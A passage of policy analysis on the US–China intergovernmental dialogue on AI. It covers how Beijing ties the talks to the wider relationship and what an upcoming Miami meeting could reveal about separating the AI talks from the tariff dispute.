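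Beijing has also tied the dialogue to the wider relationship. In May the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called exchanges on AI integral to that relationship and said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The statement supports the talks while relations are good, but Beijing could also cite it to suspend them if Washington approves another large arms sale to Taiwan.

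The same two presidents will take up tariffs and AI again when they meet in Miami in mid-December. If they fail to settle the tariffs but still set a date for their AI experts to meet, that will be better evidence that the AI talks are separate from the tariff dispute than the autumn summits were, because both sides had a trade deal to protect then.
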